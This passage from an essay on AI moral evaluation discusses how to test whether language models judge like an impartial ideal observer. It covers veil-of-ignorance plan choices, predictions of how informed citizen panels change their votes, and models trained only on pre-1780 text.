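| Gives the Taves the name of a real group that people usually think of as privileged | Switches to Plan A | Learnt sympathies, from professional writing or post-training |
| Puts the original question many times to the base model | Splits between the plans much as writers on such policies do | Corpus averaging in the base model, with post-training responsible for the later steadiness |
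| The same | Nearly always Plan B | Something learnt in pretraining, which may be genuine abstraction or the dominant outlook |

In the first test, the tester has to ask a model playing an Orin which plan is just. If she asks which plan it would vote for and it answers Plan A, it may have correctly predicted how an Orin would vote, which would be no evidence that the model itself is partial.

Real groups also have histories, and a history of unfair treatment might be a good reason to give a group more care. Neuman wants a model to consider such barriers when they affect people's opportunities. If a tester replaces a real group's name with an invented one without giving the invented group the same history, she changes a relevant fact as well as the name.

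A model's choices behind the veil can show which rule it follows. If the model has an equal chance of landing in each group, its expected hours are (12 + 8 + 2)/3 ≈ 7.3 under Plan A and (9 + 8 + 6)/3 ≈ 7.7 under Plan B. If its chances match the groups' sizes, its expected hours are 10.2 under Plan A and 8.5 under Plan B. A model that maximizes average hours should choose Plan B when the chances are equal and Plan A when they match the groups' sizes. A model that gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls did, should choose Plan B in both cases.

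Both of these models would be impartial, because their verdicts wouldn't depend on which group is which. But when the chances match the population, their verdicts would still differ on which plan is just. Neuman's tests can expose a model that only sounds impartial, but they can't show which impartial rule an ideal observer would follow.

### Comparing models with better-informed people

Kawall recommends that people who disagree about an ideal observer's reaction first make sure they all have the same relevant information, and as much of it as possible. They should then correct for their biases, partly by talking to one another. The result would still be a human judgement, but closer to an ideal judge's than their initial opinions. Sarat and Vidmar used the first step in their study of informed opinion on the death penalty in the 1970s. Researchers could use both steps to test a language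 model.

They could recruit a panel of strangers and give them short descriptions of forty family disputes, including Ruth's. The panel would vote on each dispute, then spend several weekends hearing from doctors, paid carers and people who had moved away from an ailing parent. The panel members would then argue about the cases in small groups and vote again. A model would see only the descriptions and the first votes, and would have to predict the second votes. The panel would have to meet after the model's training had ended.

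Most opinions probably wouldn't change, so the overall score could be misleading. Suppose the majority changes its mind about eight of the forty disputes, and the model predicts ten changes, six of them correctly. The table compares the model with a rule that repeats the first vote.

| | Majority changed (8 disputes) | Majority stayed the same (32 disputes) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the first vote | 0 right | 32 right | 80% |
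| Model | 6 right | 28 right | 85% |

The model is only five points ahead overall, but it predicted three-quarters of the changes from descriptions that left out the information that caused them. This would be better evidence than any agreement with uninformed opinion, because a model that had learnt only what people usually think would tend to predict the first vote again. Researchers should also ask people with relevant experience, such as family mediators, to make the same predictions. If the mediators predicted seven of the eight changes with fewer false alarms, Ruth would do better to ask a mediator.

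The panel could also change its mind for bad reasons. A confident speaker might sway the others, or people might give in because they wanted to go home. It would help to run several panels with different members and the evidence in a different order. If they all reached the same verdict on Ruth's case, one persuasive member or the order of the evidence would be an unlikely explanation. If they disagreed, there would be no single informed verdict for the model to predict, and a good model would predict the disagreement.

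The researchers would also have to keep the model away from the panel. If it wrote the briefing papers or answered the members' questions, it might persuade them to move towards its prediction. And the researchers would have to choose what the panel hears. A panel that heard from six exhausted carers and nobody who had moved away would know more than it did before, but might judge Ruth less well.

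### Models that have read only old books

Some changes of mind take longer than a weekend. John Newton's views on the slave trade changed over decades, and Britain's took longer. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1780 and check whether its verdicts are closer to later opinion than to the opinion of the time. ProgressGym, which includes models trained on text from different centuries, shows that building such models is possible.

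The researcher would ask the old model two questions about each practice: what most people think of it, and what someone who knew all the relevant facts and had nothing to gain would think of it. She would have to word the second question the same way for every practice, because a question that mentioned conditions on slave ships would give away part of the answer. If the answers to the first question matched the opinions of 1780 and the answers to the second came much closer to those of 1880, that would suggest that the model could use people's writing to correct some of their errors, which an approximate ideal judge has to do.

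Such a result is hard to interpret. Later text can leak into the training data through modern introductions and wrongly dated books. Some writers before 1780 had also already condemned slavery, so the model may only have chosen the better of two existing opinions. Choosing well would still be valuable, but a model that did only this might not help with a prejudice that nobody has yet questioned.

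The third difficulty is that the best-known moral changes of the past 250 years resemble one another. The abolition of slavery, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals all extended concern to groups that earlier societies had neglected. A model that guessed at random would have only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten such changes right, but one that always predicted wider concern might get all ten right without judging any of them separately.

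The researcher could make the test harder by including cases where public opinion moved away from what an informed judge would think. During the nineteenth century, many educated Europeans became more confident that science had proved a hierarchy of races. A model that forecasts public opinion well would predict this change, but one that predicts an informed judge's views well would not, because the belief rested on false claims about biology. The researcher can establish that those claims were false without appealing to her own moral views, so in cases like this she can tell the two kinds of prediction apart. Where opinion changed without any factual discovery, she would have to decide for herself whether it had improved.

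Researchers can't run this test on past changes with models trained on today's text, because that text includes how things turned out. They could record the models' answers to the second question now and compare them with informed opinion in twenty years. By then, though, many people will have asked the same models for advice, and a prediction may come true partly because that advice influenced their opinions.
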